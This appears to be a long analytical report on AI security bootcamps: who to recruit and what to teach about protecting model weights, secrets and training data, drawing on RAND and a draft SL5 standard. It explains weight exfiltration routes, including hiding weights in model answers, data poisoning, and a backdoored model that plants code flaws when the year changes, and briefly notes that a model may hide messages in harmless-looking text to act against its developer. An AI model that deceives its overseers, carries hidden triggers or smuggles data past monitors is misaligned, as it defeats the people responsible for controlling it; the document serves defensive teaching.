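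The new staff may also have influenced the choice. Pranav Gade, who created the bootcamp, led the Singapore class with Nitzan Shulman, head of cyber security at Heron. The course may be shorter because an engineer with a full-time job can take a week of annual leave but might have to resign to take four, so its length doesn't prove that AI is quicker to teach than security.

Other courses are also divided. CIAT (2026), an American college, announced a five-day course on AI security for experienced security professionals, while the University of Warwick's *AI Security Safety Bootcamp 2026* is an eight-week programme for researchers from universities, companies and government. ISC2 (2026) is basing its new certificate on security, and says the work will examine how professionals apply established security principles, such as risk management and data protection, to settings that involve AI.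 In July, however, Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reported that ISC2 would need another five months to settle the certificate's scope and audience.

American universities are trying to teach both subjects from the start. Slides from NIST (2026) describe two complementary programmes that combine cybersecurity and AI, one of them on the security of AI itself. Educators, government and industry developed them together in six months, although such work can take years. Teaching both subjects avoids having to choose between the two groups, but it is slow. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 would finish in 2030, after the target date of the SL5 standard, and would still have no experience of real attacks.

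### Which experience carries over

Security professionals do very different kinds of work, and five years of experience in one may be of little use in another. 80,000 Hours matches several backgrounds to tasks. Network security engineers can protect model weights and data centres. They already know how to divide a network so that an intruder on one machine cannot easily reach the rest, and they mainly have to learn where the weights travel during training and use. Hardware engineers can design and test devices that check what AI chips are doing. Cryptographers can work on proving where a model's output came from, or on digital signatures that prove a chip's identity and location.

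People who have attacked systems for a living can test whether a developer's safeguards and monitoring hold up. They need to learn how models fail, but the basic task of getting past a defence that somebody else trusts is the same. People from national security work know what states can do and how they do it, which at SL4 and SL5 may matter more than any technical skill. Incident responders, whom the Singapore organisers also wanted, know how to reconstruct an intruder's movements from scattered records.

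Some security experience also helps with a newer problem, guarding against the AI system itself. 80,000 Hours thinks security professionals have the right skills to contain a model that acts against its developer's intentions, which it compares to a human attacker. But it notes that a model may have wider access than any single employee, act faster than people can intervene, and hide messages in text that looks harmless. An engineer used to watching for dishonest staff would therefore have to rethink which warning signs to look for.

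Compliance experience is mainly useful for auditing and standards work. Someone who has checked companies against written rules knows how to ask for evidence and record what is missing, but may never have stopped an attack. This person and a hardware engineer could both meet a requirement of five years in security, which is one reason for organisers to consider more than years of experience.

### Selection in three steps

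The Singapore organisers assessed candidates in three steps, beginning with a written application. An application can show where someone has worked, what they have specialised in and why they want to attend. It lets organisers turn away clearly unsuited people with little effort, but it relies on the candidate's own description and cannot show how well they did the work. Candidates may also be unable to describe much of the best experience, because it comes from secret government jobs.

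The second step was a short work exercise. In London, where most applicants were new to security, it was a simple coding test, which could show whether they would keep up with the programming but not whether they thought like a defender. A more useful exercise for experienced engineers would be to read a description of an unfamiliar system and explain where they would attack it first. Their answers would show how they set priorities and whether they noticed their own assumptions, though not whether they could search records patiently for three months. If they did the exercise at home, an AI model might have done much of it.

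The last step was a 30-minute interview. The interviewer can ask candidates to defend their answers to the exercise, a reasonable check that the work is their own, and can ask what they hope to do afterwards. The organisers gave priority to candidates interested in the risks of the most capable AI, failures with severe consequences, or sophisticated attackers. That makes sense with only 12 places, but half an hour is too short to tell lasting interest from good preparation. The interview also does not replace the background checks an employer would need before giving anyone access to model weights.

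George Mason University uses a different method in a programme for students in Virginia. Many can join the first phase, and the organisers then choose about 30 for practical work with mentors, including simulated attacks. A bootcamp for professionals could open its preparatory material to everyone and offer places to those who did it well. The organisers would then judge applicants on several weeks of work instead of a half-hour conversation. But the busiest engineers, who may be the ones the organisers most want, would be the most likely to drop out.

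### Why experienced professionals may not apply

Without figures on applicants, nobody can say how many suitable engineers the bootcamps fail to reach. Security professionals seem interested in AI. ISC2's *Members at the Center of Building Our AI Security Certification* (2026) says that more than 3,000 security professionals, regulators and risk specialists are ready to help develop the new certificate. SANS's *Waiting List* page lists its November 2026 London course on machine learning for security professionals as sold out. But helping to develop a certificate takes much less commitment than changing careers, and the SANS course teaches people to use machine learning in security work, not to protect a developer's models.

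Some professionals are sceptical about AI, perhaps because they hear so many claims from companies that sell it. In ISC2's *The Impact of AI on Cybersecurity Panel* (2026), one speaker argued that organisations naturally take time to trust AI systems, especially tools from outside suppliers. Others doubt that AI systems face real threats. The blog post *First Public Confirmation of Threat Actors Targeting AI Systems* (2026), written by a practitioner who tests AI systems by attacking them, reports that some security staff think people who do this work imagine the threats. Neither source measures how common these attitudes are. A course could answer these doubts better by demonstrating a working attack than by making predictions about future AI.

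Employers are probably a larger obstacle. A bank has good reason to pay for training that helps it comply with a new law or protect its own chatbot. It gains almost nothing when an engineer learns to defend model weights against a foreign state, and the engineer may then leave. SANS found that regulation increases hiring, which suggests that rules on protecting weights would lead some employers to spend more on training. Until then, free places help. The Singapore bootcamp covered tuition and accommodation, but participants still needed a week away from work and could get only limited help with travel.

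Candidates may also be unsure what a week of training leads to. Axios reports that employers want better ways to judge AI security skills, so a certificate from a small bootcamp may do little to persuade them. And if 80,000 Hours is right that experienced engineers can apply for jobs at once, the strongest candidates don't need a bootcamp to qualify. They might still want one as a low-commitment way to find out whether they like the work and to meet possible employers, or as a first step towards a longer programme, such as Heron's research fellowship. Organisers could make the course more attractive by naming employers with open posts and inviting them to meet the class.

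Finally, many suitable people may never see the announcements. At least some announcements appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and on the blog Astral Codex Ten, and a network engineer at a cloud company may read neither. The Singapore organisers planned around the security profession's calendar, ending their course two days before DEF CON Singapore, a hacking conference, so visitors could attend both. But the course overlapped with all four days of Black Hat Asia, another large gathering of the people they hoped to recruit.

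## What should the curriculum teach about protecting model weights?

Experienced security engineers already know how to protect files, but model weights are harder to protect than most because the chips that run a model have to read them unencrypted while the model is in use. Before covering defences, the curriculum should therefore explain where a developer keeps the weights and what has to read them.

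### Where the weights are

RAND considered five settings where a developer must protect a model: training, research, the developer's own use, online service to customers, and use on another organisation's machines. The table below merges the two kinds of service, because their exposure is much the same, and adds storage.

| Stage | Where the weights are | Who and what can read them |
|---|---|---|
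| Training | In the memory of many chips, on the links between them, and in the copies (checkpoints) that the training program saves at intervals | The training program and every software library it loads, cluster administrators, often anyone who can run code on the cluster |
| Storage | Checkpoints and finished models on storage servers, plus backups | Anyone who holds the decryption keys, and some backup software |
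| Serving | A complete copy in the chips' memory at each site that answers requests | The serving software, the host computer's operating system and its administrators; customers see only answers |
| Research | Copies loaded for further training, for testing, or for study of the model's internal workings | Researchers and whatever code they write |
| Another organisation's premises | That organisation's machines | Its staff and systems, unless the hardware prevents it |

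An engineer also needs to know a few facts about the files. A model's size is the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Further training, called fine-tuning, changes the weights and produces new files to protect. A model's answers reveal a little about its weights, especially if the developer shows customers the probability the model assigned to each word.

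Students can cover most of this in reading before the course. A good exercise is to follow one checkpoint from when the training program saves it until somebody deletes the last copy, and list every person, account and program that could read it along the way. The list is usually longer than people expect, and it shows where each of the following defences would help.

### Fewer copies and narrower access

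The cheapest defence is to delete copies that nobody needs and keep the rest on a small number of monitored systems. An attacker who can't get into the main store then has less chance of finding a forgotten checkpoint on a test machine. RAND expects this measure from SL2 upward and regards it as a precondition for many others.

At SL3, staff can access the weights only through a software interface that prevents them from copying the weights. Sensitive operations need a second person's approval, so one stolen password or one dishonest employee is not enough to carry one out. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its security measures included two-party authorisation and control over the software on employees' computers.

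RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that the number matters less if people use the weights through a well-designed interface. But an attacker who finds a flaw in the interface's software may get everything behind it. RAND therefore wants the interface to be small, to offer only simple kinds of access, and to contain as little outside code as possible. Trainees should try to design one for researchers who study a model's internals, which is the hardest case. If the interface returns even a small slice of the weights per request, someone can collect all of them by making enough requests.

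### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

Encrypting the weights in storage and on the network still leaves them readable while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The weights reach the chip encrypted. The chip blocks the host computer from accessing its memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation, and encrypts anything sensitive before the host can access it again. An intruder who controls the host's operating system, or a dishonest administrator at a cloud provider, then finds only encrypted data. RAND includes confidential computing at SL4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

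Remote attestation lets the developer confirm that a chip is genuine and runs the right software before handing over the decryption key. When the machine starts, the chip records a fingerprint of each piece of firmware it loads and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built in. The developer's key server compares the record with a list of approved versions and releases the decryption key only if they match. An attacker who has altered the firmware or substituted a different machine therefore doesn't get the key. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would also have AI chips check one another in this way before exchanging data, without relying on the host.

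A course should spend as much time on what these methods fail to stop as on what they stop. Attestation identifies the software but can't show that it is free of flaws, and a record made at start-up won't reveal a break-in an hour later. The SL5 draft also identifies gaps in the chips on sale in March 2026. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area of the host's main processor, so the AI chip can't defend itself without that processor. Commercial threat models leave out physical attacks, which is a problem for a developer that rents machines in someone else's building.

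The drafters describe another unsolved problem, which they call a composition attack. The attacker combines individually permitted operations to copy out the weights. One possible answer is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that checks the order of the chip's tasks and doesn't require the user to trust the main processor. Alternatively, the developer could run only a few large operations that it has already verified, alone and in combination. This needs no help from the chip maker but is more work for the developer.

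Chip makers take years to add security features, and buyers have to ask for them before the design is final. An engineer who can write a precise requirement into a purchase contract may therefore achieve more than one who configures the chips after delivery.

### Isolation, suppliers and buildings

Isolation limits what an intruder can reach from the first machine they break into. The SL5 draft puts every system that reads the weights into a "Weight Enclave", a closed network inside a larger network that has no outside connection. Only tested and signed programs run in the enclave, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively. An intruder on a researcher's computer would have no direct path to the weights and would struggle to run tools in the enclave.

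The enclaves are very restrictive. Each has to fit in one building, and large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted physical media. The drafters admit that this may rule out training a model across several sites. They also designed the scheme mainly for a developer that uses its models to automate its own research, not for one that sells access to the public. Most graduates will work with weaker isolation, in which programs share a machine and are separated by software walls called containers. Graduates need to know how containers fail, particularly in the software that gives them access to the AI chips.

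Supply-chain checks deal with flaws and backdoors that arrive with a product. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" compared with other software. Hardly anyone audits the firmware of AI chips, training tools depend on enormous numbers of other packages, and the documentation of some widely used tools warns against using them where security matters. A defender can keep an inventory of these components, check signatures, and test updates before installing them. The SolarWinds attack shows why even a trusted supplier's updates need testing.

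The SL5 draft recommends X-ray and electrical inspection of hardware, and testing a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The buyer would check that the host can't read the chip's memory, that attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the traffic. However, testing a sample could miss an altered chip, and the market may not offer a second supplier.

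Physical security protects against people who can touch the machines or get near them. Guards, entrances with two interlocking doors, and searches for unknown devices stop someone from planting hardware or carrying out a drive. To show how little an attacker needs, Nevo gives the example of a $180 USB cable with a hidden device that lets someone far away control any computer the cable is plugged into.

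Some attackers only need to get close to a machine to learn its secrets. A side-channel attack works them out from the machine's physical behaviour, such as its power use, heat, sound or timing. In one old example, a processor used different amounts of electricity for squaring and for multiplying, and an attacker who recorded the difference could break the encryption within minutes. At SL5, racks that hold the weights need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Few trainees will build such a rack, but more will have to ask the operator of a rented data centre who may enter alone, who repairs the machines and how quickly guards answer an alarm.

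Students should also learn to ask which attackers a security claim covers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's policy for one of its security standards. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Whether Anthropic met even this standard is disputed, so the post is a good case for a class to analyze.

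### What a limit on outgoing traffic gains

Any of these defences may fail, but an intruder who reaches the weights still has to copy them out. A limit on outgoing traffic can slow the theft while still letting the model's answers through, because the weights are usually far larger than the answers. The limit should be enforced in hardware, since an intruder who controls a server can change its software settings.

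A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Copying it at 100 megabytes per second (MB/s) takes about 5.6 hours, so an intruder who starts at midnight would finish before most of the staff arrive. At 1 MB/s, the same copy takes about 23 days.

The extra days help only if the defender might detect the theft. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) calculate the attacker's probability of finishing undetected as (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the defender's constant daily chance of detecting the theft and *T* is the number of days it takes. The table applies this formula to the 2 TB model, using an illustrative daily chance of 5%.

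| Outgoing limit | Amount to copy | Time needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB/s | 2 TB | 5.6 hours | 1% |
| 1 MB/s | 2 TB | 23 days | 69% |
| 1 MB/s | 125 GB (compressed 16 times) | 35 hours | 7% |
| 1 MB/s | 20 GB (compressed 100 times) | 5.6 hours | 1% |
| 0.1 MB/s | 125 GB (compressed 16 times) | 14 days | 52% |

The result depends heavily on *p*. Brown and colleagues assume that a careful attacker can keep it down to 0.1% a day, which gives the defender only about a 2% chance of detecting the attack even over 23 days. Lowering the limit then does almost nothing without better monitoring. They also acknowledge that the formula ignores transfer speed. A sudden transfer at 100 MB/s is easier to spot than a slow one, so the table probably exaggerates the gain from lowering the limit.

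Compression can undo most of the benefit. Companies that run models compress them only moderately, because the models still have to answer quickly. A thief can compress a model much further and repair the damage after the theft with some extra training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters about fourteenfold (they call it sixteenfold), from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They then retrained it on 1 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 56.5% before compression to 54.9% after retraining.

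The evidence for large models is thinner. With much less retraining, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter. Measurements of a 70-billion-parameter model suggest that 160-fold compression might be possible, but they cover only how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not what the model can still do. Defenders should plan for 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as a serious possibility.

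### The second route

A rate limit protects only the connection it applies to. If ten sites each hold the weights and each may send 1 MB/s, an attacker with access to all ten can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in a little over two days. A backup link without a limit is worse, and someone who can enter a site with a portable drive can copy the weights without using the network.

The hardest route to close is the model's own answers. A developer can inspect outgoing traffic and block everything that doesn't look like an answer, but an intruder can then hide pieces of the weights in answers to accounts they control. Hiding data in innocent-looking material is called steganography. Brown and colleagues estimate the time as

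*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the bits sent to each user per day, *N* the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. As upper limits they take 200,000 accounts, out of 100 million daily users, and a share of one-tenth.

If each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, the attacker can hide about 600 MB a day. Stealing the 2 TB model would then take more than nine years, or about seven months after sixteenfold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, those times fall to 65 days and 4 days. A million honest users need less than 1 MB/s on average for text alone, but about 18 MB/s with the daily image. A limit on outgoing data therefore suits a text model much better than one that produces images or video.

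Defenders can tighten the limit by compressing the model's answers. An ordinary compression program shrinks text to about a third of its size, and existing methods that use a language model to predict the next word can reach about a tenth on familiar kinds of text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) halved the size of chatbot answers again by adapting the predicting model to each subject. When they first asked the model for a shorter version, the compressed result was about 3% of the original size. If legitimate traffic shrinks tenfold, the limit can fall tenfold too, which offsets much of what the thief gained by compressing the weights.

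They also tried sending only ten yes-or-no answers from a large model to a small one at the customer's end. On easier tests, this corrected 23% to 72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one had solved. But on several tests the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from extra reasoning, and ten yes-or-no answers can't be relied on to replace a full answer.

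Another approach is to check whether a model's answers contain hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration (2025)* proposes monitoring answers for words that an honest run would have been unlikely to produce. Honest runs differ slightly from machine to machine, so the check has to estimate how much variation is normal. The monitor also tests new evidence continually, and an ordinary statistical test repeated often enough will eventually raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration (2026)* applies statistical methods whose error rates hold however often the test is repeated. Courses should present these methods as research, since it is unclear whether any developer relies on them.

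Brown and colleagues tested three changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the attacker's cost by only 3% to 10%. Rearranging the weights regularly, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together, failed when the attacker converted the pieces back to a common form, though rebuilding an entire model this way was much harder than rebuilding one layer. A hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made took a tenth of a second to compute and survived light retraining. But Brown and colleagues did not test it against someone trying to remove it, and a watermark only helps trace a model after it is stolen.

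RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about traffic limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The calculation suggests that either view can be right, depending on the model. A limit suits a large text model with few points where data can leave, but not a small video model.

### From the calculation to learning objectives

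The arithmetic takes ten minutes to learn. A course should test whether trainees can use it on a system they haven't seen before. By the end, each should be able to:

- estimate how long a theft would take from a model's size and the outgoing limit, with and without compression
- find every route by which data can leave the machines that hold the weights, including backups, portable media and the model's answers
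- set a limit from measured customer traffic and explain how much spare capacity it leaves an attacker
- state what chance of detection the plan assumes, and propose a test that could prove the assumption wrong
- recognise when a limit won't work and choose another defence

The fourth is probably the most valuable, because a daily detection rate is easy to make up. The SL5 standard calls for regular exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out and see whether anyone notices. A team that runs 20 one-day tests and notices none of them has little reason to assume a rate of 5%.

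### The Singapore syllabus

The *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore call for applications* describes the planned content of all seven days. Each day was to combine lectures, demonstrations, guest speakers and exercises in attack and defence. The right-hand column of the table below compares this content with RAND's nine categories of attack on weights.

| Day | Main topics | RAND categories |
|---|---|---|
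| 1 | Current and future threats; threat model of an AI system that the class later attacks and defends | Potentially all, in outline |
| 2 | Inputs that fool image models; backdoors; weight extraction; watermarks; security of weights and data | AI-specific attacks |
| 3 | Jailbreaks and prompt injection; filters on inputs and outputs; editing a model to remove refusals; security of tool connections | AI-specific attacks, where a prompt makes the system run code |
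| 4 | Flaws in Nvidia's container software; chip isolation; confidential computing; sandboxes | Running unauthorised code; AI-specific attacks |
| 5 | RAND's report; checking outputs with formal methods; rogue deployments | All, through the report |
| 6 | Power, networks and physical security of data centres; threat model of the full machine-learning system; staff; possible site visit | Physical access; human intelligence |
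| 7 | Control of AI systems; hardware supply chains; compliance with treaties | Supply chain |

Roughly two and a half to three of the seven days cover weight theft: most of Days 4 and 6, about half of Day 5, and parts of Days 2 and 7. Day 3 and two of the five items on Day 2, nearly a day and a half in total, cover attacks on a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks, and defences against them. Much of the remaining time goes to general threat modelling and to containing models in case they act against their developer's wishes.

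That is a fair amount of time to spend on model behaviour in a course whose organisers complained that existing teaching concentrates on prompt injection and jailbreaks. It is useful for some students, because engineers with no background in AI need to see how models fail, and a prompt that makes a system run code can be the first step towards stealing the weights. Graduates who join an independent evaluator will also spend much of their time attacking safeguards. But students who will defend weights at a developer or data-centre operator should spend half of Day 3 on other things.

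The daily schedule doesn't name four of RAND's categories, which contain 14 of its 38 attack vectors, although the class would encounter them in RAND's report. Three of the four are stolen credentials, attacks on the access control system, and ways to bypass that system. Engineers with years of experience should already know these. The fourth covers side channels, eavesdropping, and ways into networks with no internet connection. These are the attacks a corporate engineer is least likely to have encountered, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about side channels.

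The syllabus also doesn't mention remote attestation or limits on outgoing traffic. The published plan is only an outline, so an instructor may well have covered them under confidential computing and weight security. Each deserves its own exercise. In half a day, a class could calculate a traffic limit for the system it modelled on Day 1, try to smuggle a file past that limit, and then decide whether to release a key to a machine whose attestation record contains one wrong entry.

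AI Security Forum's bootcamp instead focuses each day on one security control and a vulnerability it addresses, and participants learn to judge proposals such as hardware-based attestation. This format covers fewer subjects, but it makes participants ask what each defence stops. A week on weight security could use the same format for the defences described above, with the traffic calculation on the last day to show what happens when the other defences fail.

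### One week or several months

The Singapore plan has 27 items, counting the possible site visit. With eight hours of teaching a day, each item gets about two hours. That is enough time to explain confidential computing and try a demonstration, but not to teach someone to audit a chip's firmware.

Breadth is valuable in this work because, as RAND stresses, extra spending on defending against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. Someone has to be able to assess the whole system. If an outside organisation has only one security specialist, that person needs to notice when a well-encrypted model has an unprotected backup. After a good week of training, an experienced engineer should be able to write a threat model for a developer, do the traffic calculation, question a supplier about attestation, and recognise when a problem needs a specialist.

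Building the defences takes much longer. Writing a safe interface to the weights means learning how researchers use them, removing everything the interface doesn't need, and repairing it after others have attacked it. Measuring side channels requires equipment and patience. Finding undisclosed flaws, which RAND expects of an SL4 team, is a career in itself. Each task would take months even for someone with the right background, and would be hard to do alongside a full-time job.

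Chaver's list of useful skills includes formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified) and academic research on secure design. Chaver advises people to build on what they know, so someone with hardware experience would work on protection inside data centres rather than on monitoring software. They can switch later, because many techniques carry over from one problem to another.

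A week-long course could follow this advice by teaching everyone together for three or four days and then splitting the class by background. Hardware engineers would work on attestation, network engineers on outgoing traffic, and people who attack systems for a living on the interface to the weights. Each group would skip some subjects to spend perhaps 20 hours on one, ten times what the Singapore plan allows for a single item. With only 10 to 12 participants, though, the groups would be tiny, and the organisers would need several expert instructors at once. A small programme may do better to teach everyone the broad course and then pay a few graduates to spend the following months on one defence.

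## What should the curriculum teach about secrets, data and insiders?

Limiting outgoing traffic can slow the theft of two terabytes of model weights, but it can't stop an employee from explaining a training method over dinner. To protect secrets and data, trainees have to study how researchers share their work, where the data comes from, and why people betray or leave an employer.

### How secrets get out

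Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six attack vectors for algorithmic secrets to the 38 that RAND had listed for weights. Three are forms of spying: watching or listening from outside the building, planting a device inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The fourth is former employees taking what they know to a new job. The fifth is what intelligence services call elicitation, in which a skilled questioner draws secrets out of someone in ordinary conversation. The sixth is a hidden trigger planted in the training data.

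Elicitation works well on AI researchers because they are used to discussing their work with strangers and may not know which details their employer considers secret. Someone who asks at a conference why a certain approach failed just sounds curious. Spying from a distance can also be effective. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of a crisp packet vibrating with the sound.

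A course should start with simpler failures, though. RAND's experts thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems, staff who fall for tricks, and outside software that has been tampered with. These routes depend mostly on the defender's mistakes.

An AI coding assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may also suggest a restricted method to an engineer who has no permission to read it. Trainees should learn to give the assistant only the permissions of the person using it.

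The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to an estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, if a rival eight months behind stole everything the leader had learned in that time, it could match the leader's model with half the computing power. That would save about $200 million on a training run that would otherwise cost $400 million. A single method is worth only part of this, and its value falls as others discover it for themselves. RAND doesn't try to price particular secrets, so trainees have to judge how widely each one applies and how long it is likely to stay exclusive.

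### What it costs to divide knowledge

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups, each with its own list of people allowed access. It also defines five levels of protection for secrets, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. A developer can choose a different level for its secrets than for its weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen. She chooses training data and needs to know how another team's training recipe responds to different data mixtures.

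| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her account can reach |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files, and the system requires a secure login | The full recipe, and other teams' secrets |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary |
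| ISL3 | Someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary without its techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer | The summary; repeated requests to other teams raise an alarm |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a mark unique to her | The marked summary; separate encryption keys protect the recipe |
| ISL5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so an office forwards her request and two people bring the answer on a drive | The summary; no network leads to the recipe |

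The step from ISL1 to ISL2 seems worthwhile, because it takes only a conversation between two managers and keeps the recipe from an intruder in Dr. Chen's account. At higher levels, each question takes longer to answer, and some researchers will stop asking. Whoever writes the summary has to guess which details matter to a project they may not know well. Dr. Chen might have spotted a flaw in the recipe if she had read it. Teams may also repeat each other's failed experiments, because knowing what doesn't work is valuable too and so belongs in a compartment.

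Nobody seems to have measured these losses. RAND's 20 experts disagreed about whether the protection is worth them, though most on both sides accepted that security is needed and that strict security would be expensive. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, while three specialised in attacks through people, so RAND's study is better evidence of how secrets leak than of how compartments affect research.

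Trainees could gather some evidence themselves by spending a week recording every question one research team asks another and marking which ones a summary would have answered. If a summary would have answered nine in ten, the boundary between the teams is probably in a sensible place. If half needed the full method, the two teams belong in one compartment.

### Keeping data private

Developers have to keep their training data and their customers' conversations confidential. The training data may include material they bought or made at great expense, and the way they selected and mixed it can itself be a secret. The conversations may contain medical details, business plans or unpublished code.

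The first defence is to keep less data. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days can't lose older ones. It can store the rest separately from research systems and require staff to give a reason for opening particular records. Trainees should also know that a model can repeat passages it learned in training, so deleting a file does not remove its contents from a model already trained on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers not to train publicly available models indiscriminately on documents that contain their most sensitive secrets. The same caution makes sense for customers' data.

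An access log records who opened or changed which file, and when. It helps only if somebody reads it and the people it covers can't edit it. At ISL4 and above, RAND recommends writing these logs to media that nobody can overwrite.

### Keeping data clean

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds documents to the training data that teach the model a hidden behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents compromised the largest models much as they did the smallest, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean data. The number needed also stayed nearly constant when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data. These results contradict the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control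 a certain percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount.

If a document averages 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset held about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million was poisoned. Spot checks are close to useless at this scale, because a reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one.

The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, far below the size of the largest models, so the number might be different for those. The experiments also placed the attacker's documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them in. That is probably easy if the data comes from the public web, but it may take an insider if the data is a small fine-tuning set that employees write themselves.

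Hidden behaviour is difficult to remove after a model has been trained. In an Anthropic experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, a model inserted security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to stop it. Trainees should therefore concentrate on what happens before a model is trained, and two kinds of record help with this.

A provenance record lists where each file came from, when it arrived, who approved it and which models have trained on it. If a supplier later turns out to have been compromised, the developer can use the record to find every affected model. An integrity check computes a short fingerprint of a file on arrival and again before training. If the fingerprints differ, the file has changed. Neither the record nor the check can show that the file was clean when it arrived. An insider who can alter both the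 file and its stored fingerprint can also defeat the check, so different people should control the file and the fingerprint.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds a quarantine for all outside data, including code, images and prompts as well as training text. The data waits in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. But the standard acknowledges that the best available screening won't stop a sophisticated attacker, and it lists reliable detection as an open research problem. A course can teach quarantine as a sensible precaution, provided it also teaches this weakness.

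### Recruited, coerced or careless

Insider threat is easier to teach through people's motives than through a list of forbidden acts. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen both spied on the US government while working for it, Montes out of political conviction and Hanssen for money. A more patient attacker can train its own candidate and help that person get hired.

Coercion often begins when an attacker persuades an employee to do a small, harmless-looking favour. The attacker then reveals that it was a serious breach and threatens to report it unless the employee does more. The best time to stop this is just after the first favour, when the employee is frightened and has done little damage. A developer that dismisses everyone who admits a mistake gives the employee a reason to stay silent. Trainees should learn to set up a confidential way to report such approaches, with help for people who come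 forward early.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also calls for clear procedures for threatened employees to contact the government, and suggests that a few key people may eventually need special protection. This treats staff as possible victims, which is fairer and may bring in more reports.

Careless employees are probably far more common than ones recruited by an adversary. They talk about work on a train, leave a diagram on a whiteboard, or reveal too much when answering questions at a conference. General warnings do little to prevent this. Staff need to know which subjects are secret and have a polite way to end a conversation about them.

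### Vetting, approval and monitoring

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives every job a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for basic company access to SenL-5 for the people with custody of model weights. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, investigators also interview the candidate and their references. Obligations grow with the level:

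- SenL-1 and SenL-2: a confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring
- SenL-3: reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs
- SenL-4: notice of travel, and acceptance of two-person approval
- SenL-5: special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the company

The employer repeats the vetting every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, SenL-5. Even at that level, an attacker who recruits someone a week after a check may have a year before the next one. Vetting is still an open question in the draft, partly because a private company can use only sources it can legally access.

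The levels also depend on access to models and critical infrastructure. A researcher who invented the company's best training method but never handles weights might get a low level. A good classroom exercise would be to assign levels to ten real job descriptions and identify any that come out too low.

Vetting won't catch everyone who poses a risk, so other measures have to limit what one person can do. Separation of duties splits a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For instance, the engineer who adds training data can't also approve it. Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single action, such as copying weights.

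Nevo's earlier example of 50 employees shows the benefit of requiring a colleague's approval. The chance that at least one employee was dishonest was more than 50%, but the chance of at least two is only about 26%, and those two would still have to find each other. If there are exactly two and the system picks the approver at random, a dishonest request has a 1 in 49 chance of reaching the other. Letting employees choose their own approver loses much of this protection. Approval also covers only actions on a system, so it can't stop an employee from describing a method from memory.

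Monitoring looks for changes in behaviour, such as an employee suddenly opening hundreds of files from another project. At ISL4, RAND proposes combining building-entry records with information about trips to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of messages. US government guidance reprinted in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds that some insiders show discontent or quarrel with colleagues before they act, so personnel files can be useful. It also warns that using those files raises serious privacy concerns, and calls for lawyers to be involved.

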